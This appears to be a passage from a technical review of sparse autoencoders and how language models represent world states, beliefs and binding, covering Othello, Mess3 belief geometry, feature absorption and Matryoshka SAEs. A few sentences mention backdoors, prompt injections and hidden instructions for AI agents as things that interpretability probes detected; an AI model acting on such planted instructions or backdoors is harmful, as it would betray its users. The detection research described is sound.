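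An SAE applied to the token "France" could have a latent for France and perhaps another for "belongs to the first pair". The latents on the "Alice" token and the "France" token would not, on either token alone, represent that Alice lives in France. A reader would have to compare latents across the two tokens, and the usual lists of a latent's top examples do not show that comparison.

Wattenberg and Viégas warn that binding IDs could be effectively random, in which case an SAE would have nothing to learn. Feng and Steinhardt's results make this less likely for short lists, since vectors averaged over many texts also worked in new ones. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes partly worked in the task about capitals, with 71 per cent accuracy for three pairs, where chance is 33 per cent. But many mixtures of binding vectors also worked as binding IDs, provided they were far enough apart.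 The IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous region, which a list of separate directions may describe badly. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model binds things in a different way.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that position only partly explains how models retrieve answers from longer lists. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". A model can retrieve the answer through the position of the pair, through the word in the question, or through a pointer to the answer itself. They built pairs of prompts in which each route leads to a different answer, and moved the last token's activation from one prompt to the other. In lists of 20, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour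 in the middle. A causal model with all three routes reached 95 per cent agreement with the models' predictions. The latents that matter for a relation may therefore change with its place in the text.

Methods designed for binding can still read out such relations. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt decode statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from a model's activations on "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Wattenberg and Viégas describe the underlying idea as a subspace in which the activations of two tokens lie close together if the tokens are bound. Although trained on simple templates, the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When prompt injections, backdoors or gender bias led the models to answer unfaithfully, the decoded statements remained faithful to the text. The information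 is therefore available outside fixed templates, but the method compares tokens, whereas a standard SAE decomposes each token's activation separately. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens instead.

### When no token holds the whole state

Researchers can read the board from a chess or Othello model's activations at each move, but language models may not keep an equally complete record of the situation a text describes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then change them with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

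Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at the last token, "the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes for which box holds each object were less than 30 per cent accurate on objects that the text mentions (chance is about 12 per cent), while probes for whether an object is in the box in question were nearly 90 per cent accurate (chance is 50 per cent). If the model worked through the changes in order, the probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, but they did not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question.

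If so, we can't expect an SAE trained on the last token to have latents for all seven boxes. The missing state might still be spread over earlier tokens, or be in a form that linear probes cannot read. Which tokens to examine also depends on the type of model. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) looked for the final contents of beakers in the tokens that first introduced each beaker. That makes sense for BART and T5, the models in that study, because their encoders read text in both directions. In a model that reads only from left to right, those tokens cannot contain information about later changes.

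The models also handle removal differently from the task's rules. Tang and colleagues found that, given "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models attach a tag to the jar that suppresses it as an answer everywhere, instead of undoing its link with Box 2. From this they predicted mistakes that earlier tests had missed, confirmed them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag. An SAE with a latent for "this object has been removed", but none for "the jar is no longer in Box 2", could therefore be the more accurate description of such a model, even though it would look incomplete to someone who knows the task.

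## Hidden-state processes and features that are not single directions

An input often leaves the situation uncertain, and a model that predicts well then has to track how likely each possible state is. These probabilities vary continuously, so a list of yes-or-no facts cannot describe them the way it can describe the pieces on a board. In small transformers trained on artificial data, their representations form shapes in two or more dimensions, such as a triangle. No single SAE latent represents a whole shape like this, but many latents can each cover a small region of it. Attempts to reconstruct the shape from these latents have partly succeeded.

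### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated training data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and outputs a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. The researchers know the process, so they can calculate how likely an ideal observer would consider each hidden state after any sequence.

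One of these processes, Mess3, has three states and outputs the symbols A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs its new state's symbol (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

A belief is a row of three probabilities, η. When the observer sees the symbol x, the belief becomes

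η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) 1)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and outputs x. The 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying by it adds up the three numbers, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Before any symbol arrives, each state has a probability of ⅓. An A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 is still more likely than state 3 because of the earlier A.

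Because the three probabilities sum to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each symbol maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating this gives the set of possible beliefs a fractal pattern.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with 4 layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next symbol. They fitted a linear regression from its final activations to the ideal beliefs, and found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also predicted the beliefs for the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so having 64 dimensions to fit does not by itself explain the fractal.

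In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so the model might have encoded only its prediction. A second process, which repeatedly outputs two random bits and then a bit that records whether they differ, can test this. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the model's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-bit predictions. The model therefore tracks more than it needs to predict the next bit. But this result required the activations of all layers together, because no single layer contained the whole geometry, so an SAE trained on one layer could find only part of it.

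The match with the ideal beliefs is close but probably not exact. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long. The error in the recovered beliefs kept falling along with the prediction loss. In a single run ten times longer again, the error eventually rose and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express the ideal beliefs exactly and may settle on an approximation. Neither study tested whether the model uses the encoded beliefs to make its predictions.

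Othello fits the same framework. The list of moves determines the board, so the ideal belief is always certain, and each possible board is a corner of the shape formed by all possible beliefs. But a shape with a corner for every board would need far more dimensions than the model has. Shai and colleagues conclude that a model must compress such beliefs but leave open how. One way would be to store parts of the board separately.

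### Separate subspaces for independent processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with data that has known parts. They ran five processes side by side, three copies of Mess3 and two of a process called Bloch Walk, whose beliefs lie in a disc instead of a triangle. At each step, they combined the five outputs into one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer received only the token's number, which didn't reveal the five components.

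A belief about one three-state process varies in two dimensions, so five separate beliefs need 10 dimensions. A joint belief, which covers every combination of the five states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The 10 dimensions keep all the information in the joint belief as long as the processes are independent given the tokens seen so far, because the joint belief is then the product of the five separate ones.

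After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. The factored description predicts 10 dimensions, and the joint description predicts 135. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint description, but the activations of a model with 480 dimensions also fit the factored description better.

Shai and colleagues then tested whether the parts occupy separate subspaces. They varied the outputs of one process at a time, keeping the other four fixed, and found the main directions in which the activations changed. If the five subspaces share no directions, their dimensions should add up to the number needed for all the data together. The sum was 14 and the combined data needed 12, so the subspaces were nearly but not completely separate.

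Factoring also worked when each process depended on the outputs of the ones before it, but it loses information when the tokens link the beliefs. The researchers tested this by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. An unlikely token could then be noise, and that possibility affects all five of an observer's beliefs at once. The models still began by compressing their activations to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. At high noise levels they later expanded into more dimensions, which improved their predictions. At ε = 0.2 they stayed close to the factored description throughout. Recurrent networks showed a weaker tendency to factor, and one with 64 dimensions needed about 16.

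The output layer may explain part of this preference. It computes log-probabilities as weighted sums of the activations, and when the processes are independent, a token's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five components. Correct predictions therefore need only 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions at the output, however the model represents the hidden states. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that in their processes each belief corresponds exactly to a prediction of that component's next output, so the experiment can't distinguish factored beliefs from factored predictions. But the token embeddings at the model's input also had only about 12 substantial dimensions, so the structure isn't confined to the output.

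The evidence for factors is stronger here than the evidence for squares and colours on the Othello board, because the researchers built the factors in and could compare them with a specific alternative. It also complicates the idea of a part code, because each part here is a two-dimensional region and no single latent can represent a position in it.

### Covering a circle with latents

Some two-dimensional features are pairs of one-dimensional ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls these reducible and defines irreducible features to exclude them. A feature is reducible if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into two statistically independent features, or into two that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent in this way, and dog breeds could be features that are never active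 together. A circle is irreducible. However it is rotated, knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates are never independent.

Suppose such a feature's points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with the SAE's offset at the centre. Latent activations cannot be negative, so one dictionary that reconstructs every point exactly has four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. Two of them are active at almost every point, and the activations sum to 1.27 on average.

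Now take twelve latents, one every 30 degrees, like the hours on a clock. If φ is the angle between a point and a latent's direction, let the latent's activation be

f = 14.2 · ReLU(cos φ − 0.929)

An SAE's encoder can compute this, because cos φ is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. Each latent is on when the point is within about 22 degrees of its direction. At an hour mark only one latent is on, with an activation of 1, and halfway between two marks both neighbours are on at 0.52. The average L0 is 1.44, the average L1 is 0.96, and the reconstruction explains about 99 per cent of the variance. The clock latents therefore have a lower loss than the four exact ones whenever λ is above about 0.04. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that spanning a plane with as few latents as possible forces the SAE to switch on two at once, so the sparsity penalty favours more latents that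 each handle part of the feature.

Each clock latent is easy to interpret because it is active only near one hour, such as three o'clock. But no single latent represents the circle, which appears only in the angles between the latents' directions. The cosines of these angles are 0.87 for neighbours, 0.5 for latents two hours apart, 0 for those three hours apart and −1 for opposite ones. Anyone with the full table of cosines can work out the order of the latents and see that they form a loop.

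Beliefs in a triangle give a similar result. With the offset at the centre and the corners at a distance of 1, three latents pointing at the corners can reconstruct every belief in Mess3. For the belief (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), their activations are 0.303, 0.541 and 0, which is each probability minus the smallest one, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. These activations sum to 0.84, while a single latent pointing straight at this belief would need an activation of only 0.47. An L1 penalty therefore favours extra latents for directions between the corners, even though a dictionary with one latent per hidden state would be easier to understand.

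The same should happen with curves of other shapes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) cites work by Gurnee and colleagues that found character counts represented on curved manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces). A model needs these counts to break lines at a fixed width. An SAE would presumably cover such a curve with latents for overlapping ranges of counts.

An SAE can also merge independent shapes. Two circles need 24 clock latents if the SAE covers them separately, and 144 if it uses one latent for each pair of hours. As with two squares on a board, the paired latents have a lower L1, so an SAE with a large enough dictionary may learn latents for combinations of the two shapes without showing either shape cleanly.

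### Putting the shape back together

One remedy is to group latents after training by the angles between them. Engels and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of latent directions, linked the pairs that met a threshold, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They also tried spectral clustering, which uses the same similarities. They then examined the reconstructions each cluster produced with all other latents switched off.

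The method worked on artificial data that contained irreducible features. With SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, it found clusters of latents whose reconstructions formed circles, one with the days of the week in order and another with the months. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century also formed a circle. So an SAE's latents can together retain enough information to recover a shape that no single latent represents. Engels and colleagues also report interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B which indicate that the models use these circles for arithmetic with days and months.

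Clustering only groups latents that lie close together. The twelve clock latents would form one cluster at any cosine threshold below 0.87, but the four exact latents have no positive cosines between them and would stay separate. Clustering could also group latents that don't represent a continuous feature, such as latents for pairs of Othello squares, which overlap when they share a square's content. Nobody has a complete list of the shapes in a language model, so it is hard to tell how many of them clustering misses.

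A shape recovered by clustering may also include structure that the model does not represent. There are only seven days, so the circle might be just seven points in a convenient arrangement. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the positions between the days have any meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as expected if the model treats the days as seven separate states.

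Time of day, the most obvious candidate, filled little of the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had reported that earlier times shift a day towards the previous one and later times towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues also measured which hour the model predicted after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour, but moving it out of the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days and ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either.

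For the days of the week, then, seven latents could be a nearly complete description, with the circle adding only the order of the days. Mess3 is different because the points between the corners are beliefs that the model needs. Covering a shape with local latents loses little if the model uses only a few separate points and more if it uses the whole shape, and we can't tell which case applies from the latents alone.

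### Clusters in belief data

Levinson trained SAEs directly on belief data, which again came from three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks combined into 432 tokens, though with different parameters for each process. A three-layer, 128-dimensional transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. The SAEs were TopK, with 256 latents and K from 3 to 25. Levinson grouped the latents whose directions lay near a common low-dimensional subspace, then used another network to fit each group's contribution to the residual stream with a triangle or a similar shape with more corners.

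At the best settings, K = 12 and six groups, five groups each matched a different process and the sixth was noise. Linear regressions from these five groups predicted the true beliefs unevenly. R² on new data was 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the Mess3 processes and 0.55 and 0.58 for the Bloch Walks, an average of 0.61. Choosing the best settings required the true beliefs, although Levinson describes the recovery as unsupervised. A regression from the original activations would show how much of the unexplained 39 per cent of the variance the SAE and the clustering lost, and how much the transformer never encoded linearly.

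Individual latents did cover regions of the triangles and discs, as in the clock example, but they weren't specific to one process. One latent in the best group was most active near the same corner of all three triangles and near the centre of both discs. We would expect this if the SAE covers combinations of independent beliefs, although Levinson shows only two latents this way.

Levinson also applied the method to the language model Gemma-2-9B, using an existing SAE with 16,384 latents. Nobody knows the true hidden states in this model, so the method could fit a triangle where the model has only three separate alternatives, each with its own latents. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the fitted shape predicts next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. The test covered thirteen groups that had passed an earlier geometric screening, along with three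 random groups for comparison. Five of the thirteen passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the random groups did.

There are too few groups for this difference to mean much. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all three random ones would still fail about 29 per cent of the time. The earlier screening is somewhat better evidence, since 13 real groups passed it and only 3 random ones did. The prediction test also gives the fitted shape an advantage, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers and a latent's activation is only one. If a group represents three separate alternatives, a single latent's activation can separate its own alternative from the other two but not those two from each other, while the position separates all three. A group could therefore pass even if it represents only separate alternatives, which is the explanation the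 test was meant to exclude. A fairer test would compare the position with the best two or three latents together.

Levinson considers a group of six latents the most convincing case because it passed the prediction test and scored highest when used to steer the model's text (0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group). Its three corners seem to correspond to the third, first and second person. But a second language model that judged the text could barely recognise the second-person corner even without steering, and steering worked mainly between the other two. A single direction could represent the remaining contrast between first and third person.

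## Large language models, where no board is known

Nobody has a complete list of the facts that a model represents when it reads a page of text, so coverage and board reconstruction have no equivalent for language models. Researchers instead check how well an SAE rebuilds the activations, whether the latents for a few chosen concepts are reliable, and whether the latents help with practical tasks. SAEs can rebuild most of an activation from a few dozen latents, but standard designs often split general concepts into special cases. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect, a linear probe usually works at least as well as SAE latents.

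### What a sparse description costs

OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained SAEs on large commercial models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

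*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides downloadable SAEs for every layer of the five open Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 260,000 latents, with a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers of each model also have dictionaries of up to a million latents, with targets of 10, 50 and 150. The training loss penalises any departure from the target, so L0 reflects the researchers' choice and doesn't measure how many features the model uses. Reconstruction quality doesn't determine that number either. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a single SAE on Gemma-2-2B that can run at different values of L0. It reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 active latents.

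At a given sparsity, the variance an SAE explains depends on the model and the range of text. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 20. These explained 94 per cent of the variance in the small model Pythia-160M but only 73 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained for a single domain explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general SAEs of the first Gemma Scope release at every L0.

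Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, compared three open suites by their relative fidelity,

fidelity = 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

at the last token of a prompt. Gemma Scope 2 scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on a 4-billion-parameter model, depending on the layer. Qwen-Scope scored between 0.45 and 0.73, and Llama-Scope between 0.26 and 0.55. At a fidelity of 0.26, the error is 74 per cent as long as the activation and has 55 per cent of its squared length. High values can be flattering, because the formula measures length from zero. A large component that all activations share is easy to reconstruct and raises the score.

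Loss recovered can also be misleadingly high, because replacing an activation with zeros does so much damage. Suppose a model's ordinary loss is 2.5 and zeros raise it to 12.5, roughly the loss from random guessing with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A loss recovered of 98 per cent then means a loss of 2.7. The probability the model gives to the correct next token is typically 18 per cent lower than before, a considerable loss of ability. McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the increase in loss itself.

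### Why these scores can't replace a board

In the board games, a low score for single latents counts against the SAE, because linear probes can read nearly every square. For text, researchers can label only a few concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a passage. They can use these labels to show that a dictionary lacks a good latent for one of the concepts, but not that the dictionary is complete or that its units are the right size. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

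Automated interpretability scores have the same limitation. They measure whether people can describe a latent, but not whether the latent is a part or a combination. The score comes from a test in which a language model reads texts where the latent is on and texts where it is off, writes an explanation of the difference, and uses the explanation to sort new texts. A latent for "C4 is mine and C5 is empty" is a combination, but it could get a perfect score because its meaning is easy to state.

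McDougall and colleagues found that latents that are on less often tend to be slightly easier to explain. They also penalised very frequent latents, and a strong version of this penalty eliminated all latents that were on for more than 10 per cent of tokens. The same limit would eliminate a part code in Othello. If the three contents of a square are equally likely, "C4 is mine" holds in 33 per cent of positions and a given filling of two squares holds in 11 per cent, so only latents for three or more squares would survive. Many grammatical properties, such as past tense, are also common, so the penalty may favour specific latents over general ones in language too.

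### Splitting and absorption

The first letter of a word is one of the few properties of text that resemble a fact about a board, because a program can check it and a linear probe can read it from a model's activations. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al.) uses this property to test whether SAEs keep general concepts intact.

Suppose a model represents the word "elephant" as e + c, where e is the direction for "starts with E" and c is the direction for everything specific to elephants. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. A faithful dictionary has one latent for e and one for c, and both are active on "elephant". An SAE can use one active latent instead of two by changing the second latent's direction to (e + c)/√2, which reconstructs the whole word with an activation of 1.41. The "starts with E" latent must then stay off for "elephant". It does so if its encoder weights are e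 − c, because the dot product is 0 for "elephant" and 1 for "eagle" or "engine". The reconstruction is unchanged, but L0 falls from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to 1.41, as happens when an SAE merges two squares.

In feature absorption, a general latent for "starts with E" comes to mean "starts with E, except in 'elephant'". In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace the general one. For example, if commas, full stops and question marks each have a latent that includes the punctuation direction, the SAE no longer needs a separate latent for punctuation. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty but still benefits from both, because each latent it saves leaves room for another.

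*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda, shows absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. Anyone who relied on the larger dictionary would wrongly conclude that the model did not treat Lily as a girl's name.

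The first-letter test measures feature absorption and splitting in larger models. It uses probes to find the direction for each first letter, then identifies the latents that match. The absorption rate is how often these latents fail to fire on a word starting with that letter because a latent for the specific word fires instead. Splitting is measured by the number of latents needed to detect a letter well. Bussmann and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, it had an absorption rate of 0.49 and needed an average of three latents per letter.

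More training data can worsen absorption even when the usual scores show no sign of it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million randomly chosen examples recovered 99.5 per cent of the loss and had an absorption score of about 0.10. With 500 million examples, the figures were 99.7 per cent and 0.21. Both SAEs had 1,700 to 1,900 latents on at once, which is far from sparse, so the size of the increase may differ in more typical SAEs.

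Absorption may also explain part of the gap between coverage and board reconstruction in chess. If a latent for a white knight on f3 turns off whenever a latent for a familiar opening is on, coverage falls, but board reconstruction can still use the opening latent. Nobody has reported an equivalent of the first-letter test for chess, though it would be easy to run because the true boards are known.

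### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent general latents from developing such holes. The latents have a fixed order. In the main version for Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 form the next, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to all 65,536. The encoder computes the activations once, and BatchTopK chooses which latents are on. The decoder then makes five reconstructions, each from the active latents in one of the nested dictionaries. Leaving aside a term that revives dead latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

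L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m uses only the first m latents. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every input as well as it can by itself, which favours latents that are useful for many inputs. Later latents can then add detail.

In the "elephant" example, suppose the latent for E is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "elephant" is among the last to be added. Four of the five reconstructions then lack the "elephant" latent. If the latent for E is on, the error in each of these four is c, with a squared length of 1. If it is off, the error is e + c, with a squared length of 2. Absorption therefore frees one latent but adds 4 to the loss every time "elephant" appears.

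On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and needed only one latent per letter. They explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. At higher values of L0, the language model predicted text about as well with either reconstruction. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

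Variants of the design show a tradeoff between low absorption and good reconstruction. When Bussmann and colleagues gave less weight to the smaller dictionaries' errors, the language model's predictions improved but absorption increased. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had the same effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but the model lost more performance and the latents became harder to explain.

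Bussmann and colleagues also tested whether latents contain smaller common parts, which Grindrod's list of labels could not show. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. The meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the first SAE, with about four active at a time. In the largest dictionaries tested, it explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions of a BatchTopK SAE and 42 per cent for a Matryoshka SAE. Latents in standard dictionaries therefore have more in common than those in Matryoshka dictionaries, but this doesn't show that they combine concepts as "red triangle" does. Latents for commas and full stops would also have a common part if each included the direction for punctuation.

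On chess, Matryoshka SAEs only matched the other designs, and they fell behind at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues partly attribute the decline to the chess model's small size and treat Gemma as the more relevant test, but chess is the only case in their comparison with a complete state to check the latents against.

A better explanation may be that nesting protects general concepts from their special cases, and few concepts on a board are special cases of others. A knight on f3, for example, is no more general than a bishop on g4. A small inner dictionary could still discourage combinations, but only if it were the right size. For the idealised Othello board, it would need at least 192 latents to hold every part and fewer than 288 to exclude a full code for pairs. Researchers can calculate this range for a board, but for language they would first need to know how many parts there are.

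Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* web page that this training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious and list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open problem.

### Trees, pursuit and memory

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Tue Cao and colleagues (not the group that compared SAEs on Othello) built these links into their Tree SAE. Each latent has at most one parent and can be on only when its parent is. During training, the method moves dead latents to parents that still have large errors. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better.

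Cao and colleagues also showed that a parent and child latent can be unrelated in meaning even if the parent is on whenever the child is. One latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly on whenever another latent responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". They therefore trained a probe for each child's concept, and counted a pair only if both latents were among the five whose directions were closest to the probe's. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than the other designs, though they also had many dead latents. A tree can place a particular company under the more general "company name", but it can't fully represent binding, because a latent can have only one parent and "C4 is mine" belongs both with the other facts about C4 and with the other facts about "mine".

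A standard SAE encoder scores all latents at once. Matching pursuit, which Costa and colleagues used in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), instead selects the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, this method recovered structure that BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs missed. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the four designs they tested, but did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret. Greedy selection also tends to favour combinations. If a dictionary contains both the parts and the pair, the pair's direction has a dot product of 1.41 with the activation and each part has only 1, so the pair is selected first.

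Other designs address SAEs' separate treatment of each token, since a topic or situation usually lasts for many tokens. Temporal SAEs, introduced by Bhalla and colleagues in 2026, reserve some latents for high-level content and train them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, temporal SAEs explained 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 73 per cent for BatchTopK. The high-level latents did not clearly stay active for longer than the others, so reserving latents for high-level content may not ensure that they capture it.

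In the Persistent SAEs of Luo and colleagues, each latent learns how long to last. If a_t is a latent's sparse activation at token t, its state is

h_t = γ h_(t−1) + (1 − γ) a_t

and the decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. Training sets a separate γ between 0 and 0.999 for each latent. With γ at 0.99, a state fades to half its strength in 69 tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the reconstruction was as good as BatchTopK's. Most latents learned to fade quickly, and the slow ones tracked broader content. When Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects, a probe using the slowest latents could identify the current subject nearly as well as one using latents chosen with the help of labels. In another test, they looked for signs that a document had contained hidden instructions for an AI agent. Slow latents kept this signal better than other SAEs did over the next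 350 tokens. But they were harder to explain, with an automated interpretability score of 0.79 compared with 0.89 for the fast ones.

Gradual fading suits topics better than world states. A knight stays on f3 until it moves, and then it is gone at once. A state with γ at 0.99 would weaken while the knight was still there, unless the latent kept being activated. It would also keep 99 per cent of its strength on the token after the knight moved. To represent a fact like the knight's position, a latent would need to hold its value until something replaced it.

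### Practical tests

SAEBench, a set of benchmarks by Karvonen and colleagues, tests SAEs on several tasks besides reconstruction. In sparse probing, a classifier detects a concept from only one or a few latents. Another task starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which the nurses are women. Researchers switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. A third task switches off latents for one concept and measures whether classifiers for other concepts still work. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than six other designs on the last two tasks, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to which SAE separates concepts best.

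These tasks compare SAEs with one another. Comparisons with simpler methods were mostly disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used SAE latents to detect known concepts in difficult conditions, with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The latents should have helped most here, because a classifier with little data benefits from starting with the right concepts. They sometimes beat the other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

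Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 from probes trained to recognise harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. No single SAE latent was good enough, and probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on new kinds of request. The team then deprioritised fundamental SAE research, although it later released Gemma Scope 2.

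A linear probe has an advantage in such tests because it receives labels and can use everything in the activation, including whatever the SAE's reconstruction omits, so its success doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. But if harmful intent were a single feature and the SAE had found it, one latent should have been enough to detect it. Either the model represents harmful intent as a combination of several features, or the SAE has split it up or missed part of it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations if they had a known state to check against, as they do with a board game.

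Some of the newest evidence concerns whether latents can change a model's output. Qian and Scherrer studied translation in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by copying the activation at the last token of one prompt into another, one layer at a time. The output began to switch to English at layers 15 and 16. Adding the average difference between the two groups of activations worked as well, so a single direction was enough. These changes put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English, but changes made with the SAE's latents left the figure at its normal 0 to 5 per cent. Larger sets of latents and stronger changes did not help.

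The SAE had a fidelity of at least 0.90 in this model, so poor overall reconstruction doesn't explain the failure. But the 50 most relevant latents could account for only 48 per cent of the squared length of the English direction at layer 15, compared with 80 per cent at layer 13. The direction may make up too little of the activation for the SAE to learn good latents for it, as may also be true of single squares in Othello-GPT's later layers. Qian and Scherrer point out that another dictionary, or another way to choose latents, might succeed. They also found that a direction separating closely related languages was easy to build from latents, but in that case even copying the original activation rarely changed the language. The English results are stronger evidence against the SAE because an intervention without latents did work for English.

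Liu and Deng (2026) give opposing evidence in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They calculated from the weights alone which next tokens each latent makes more likely, and looked for latents whose top tokens are related, such as "ice", "frozen" and "freezer". Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the latents in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models had related top tokens. They then switched off such latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, this changed the predicted token's score more than switching off another latent of matched size did.

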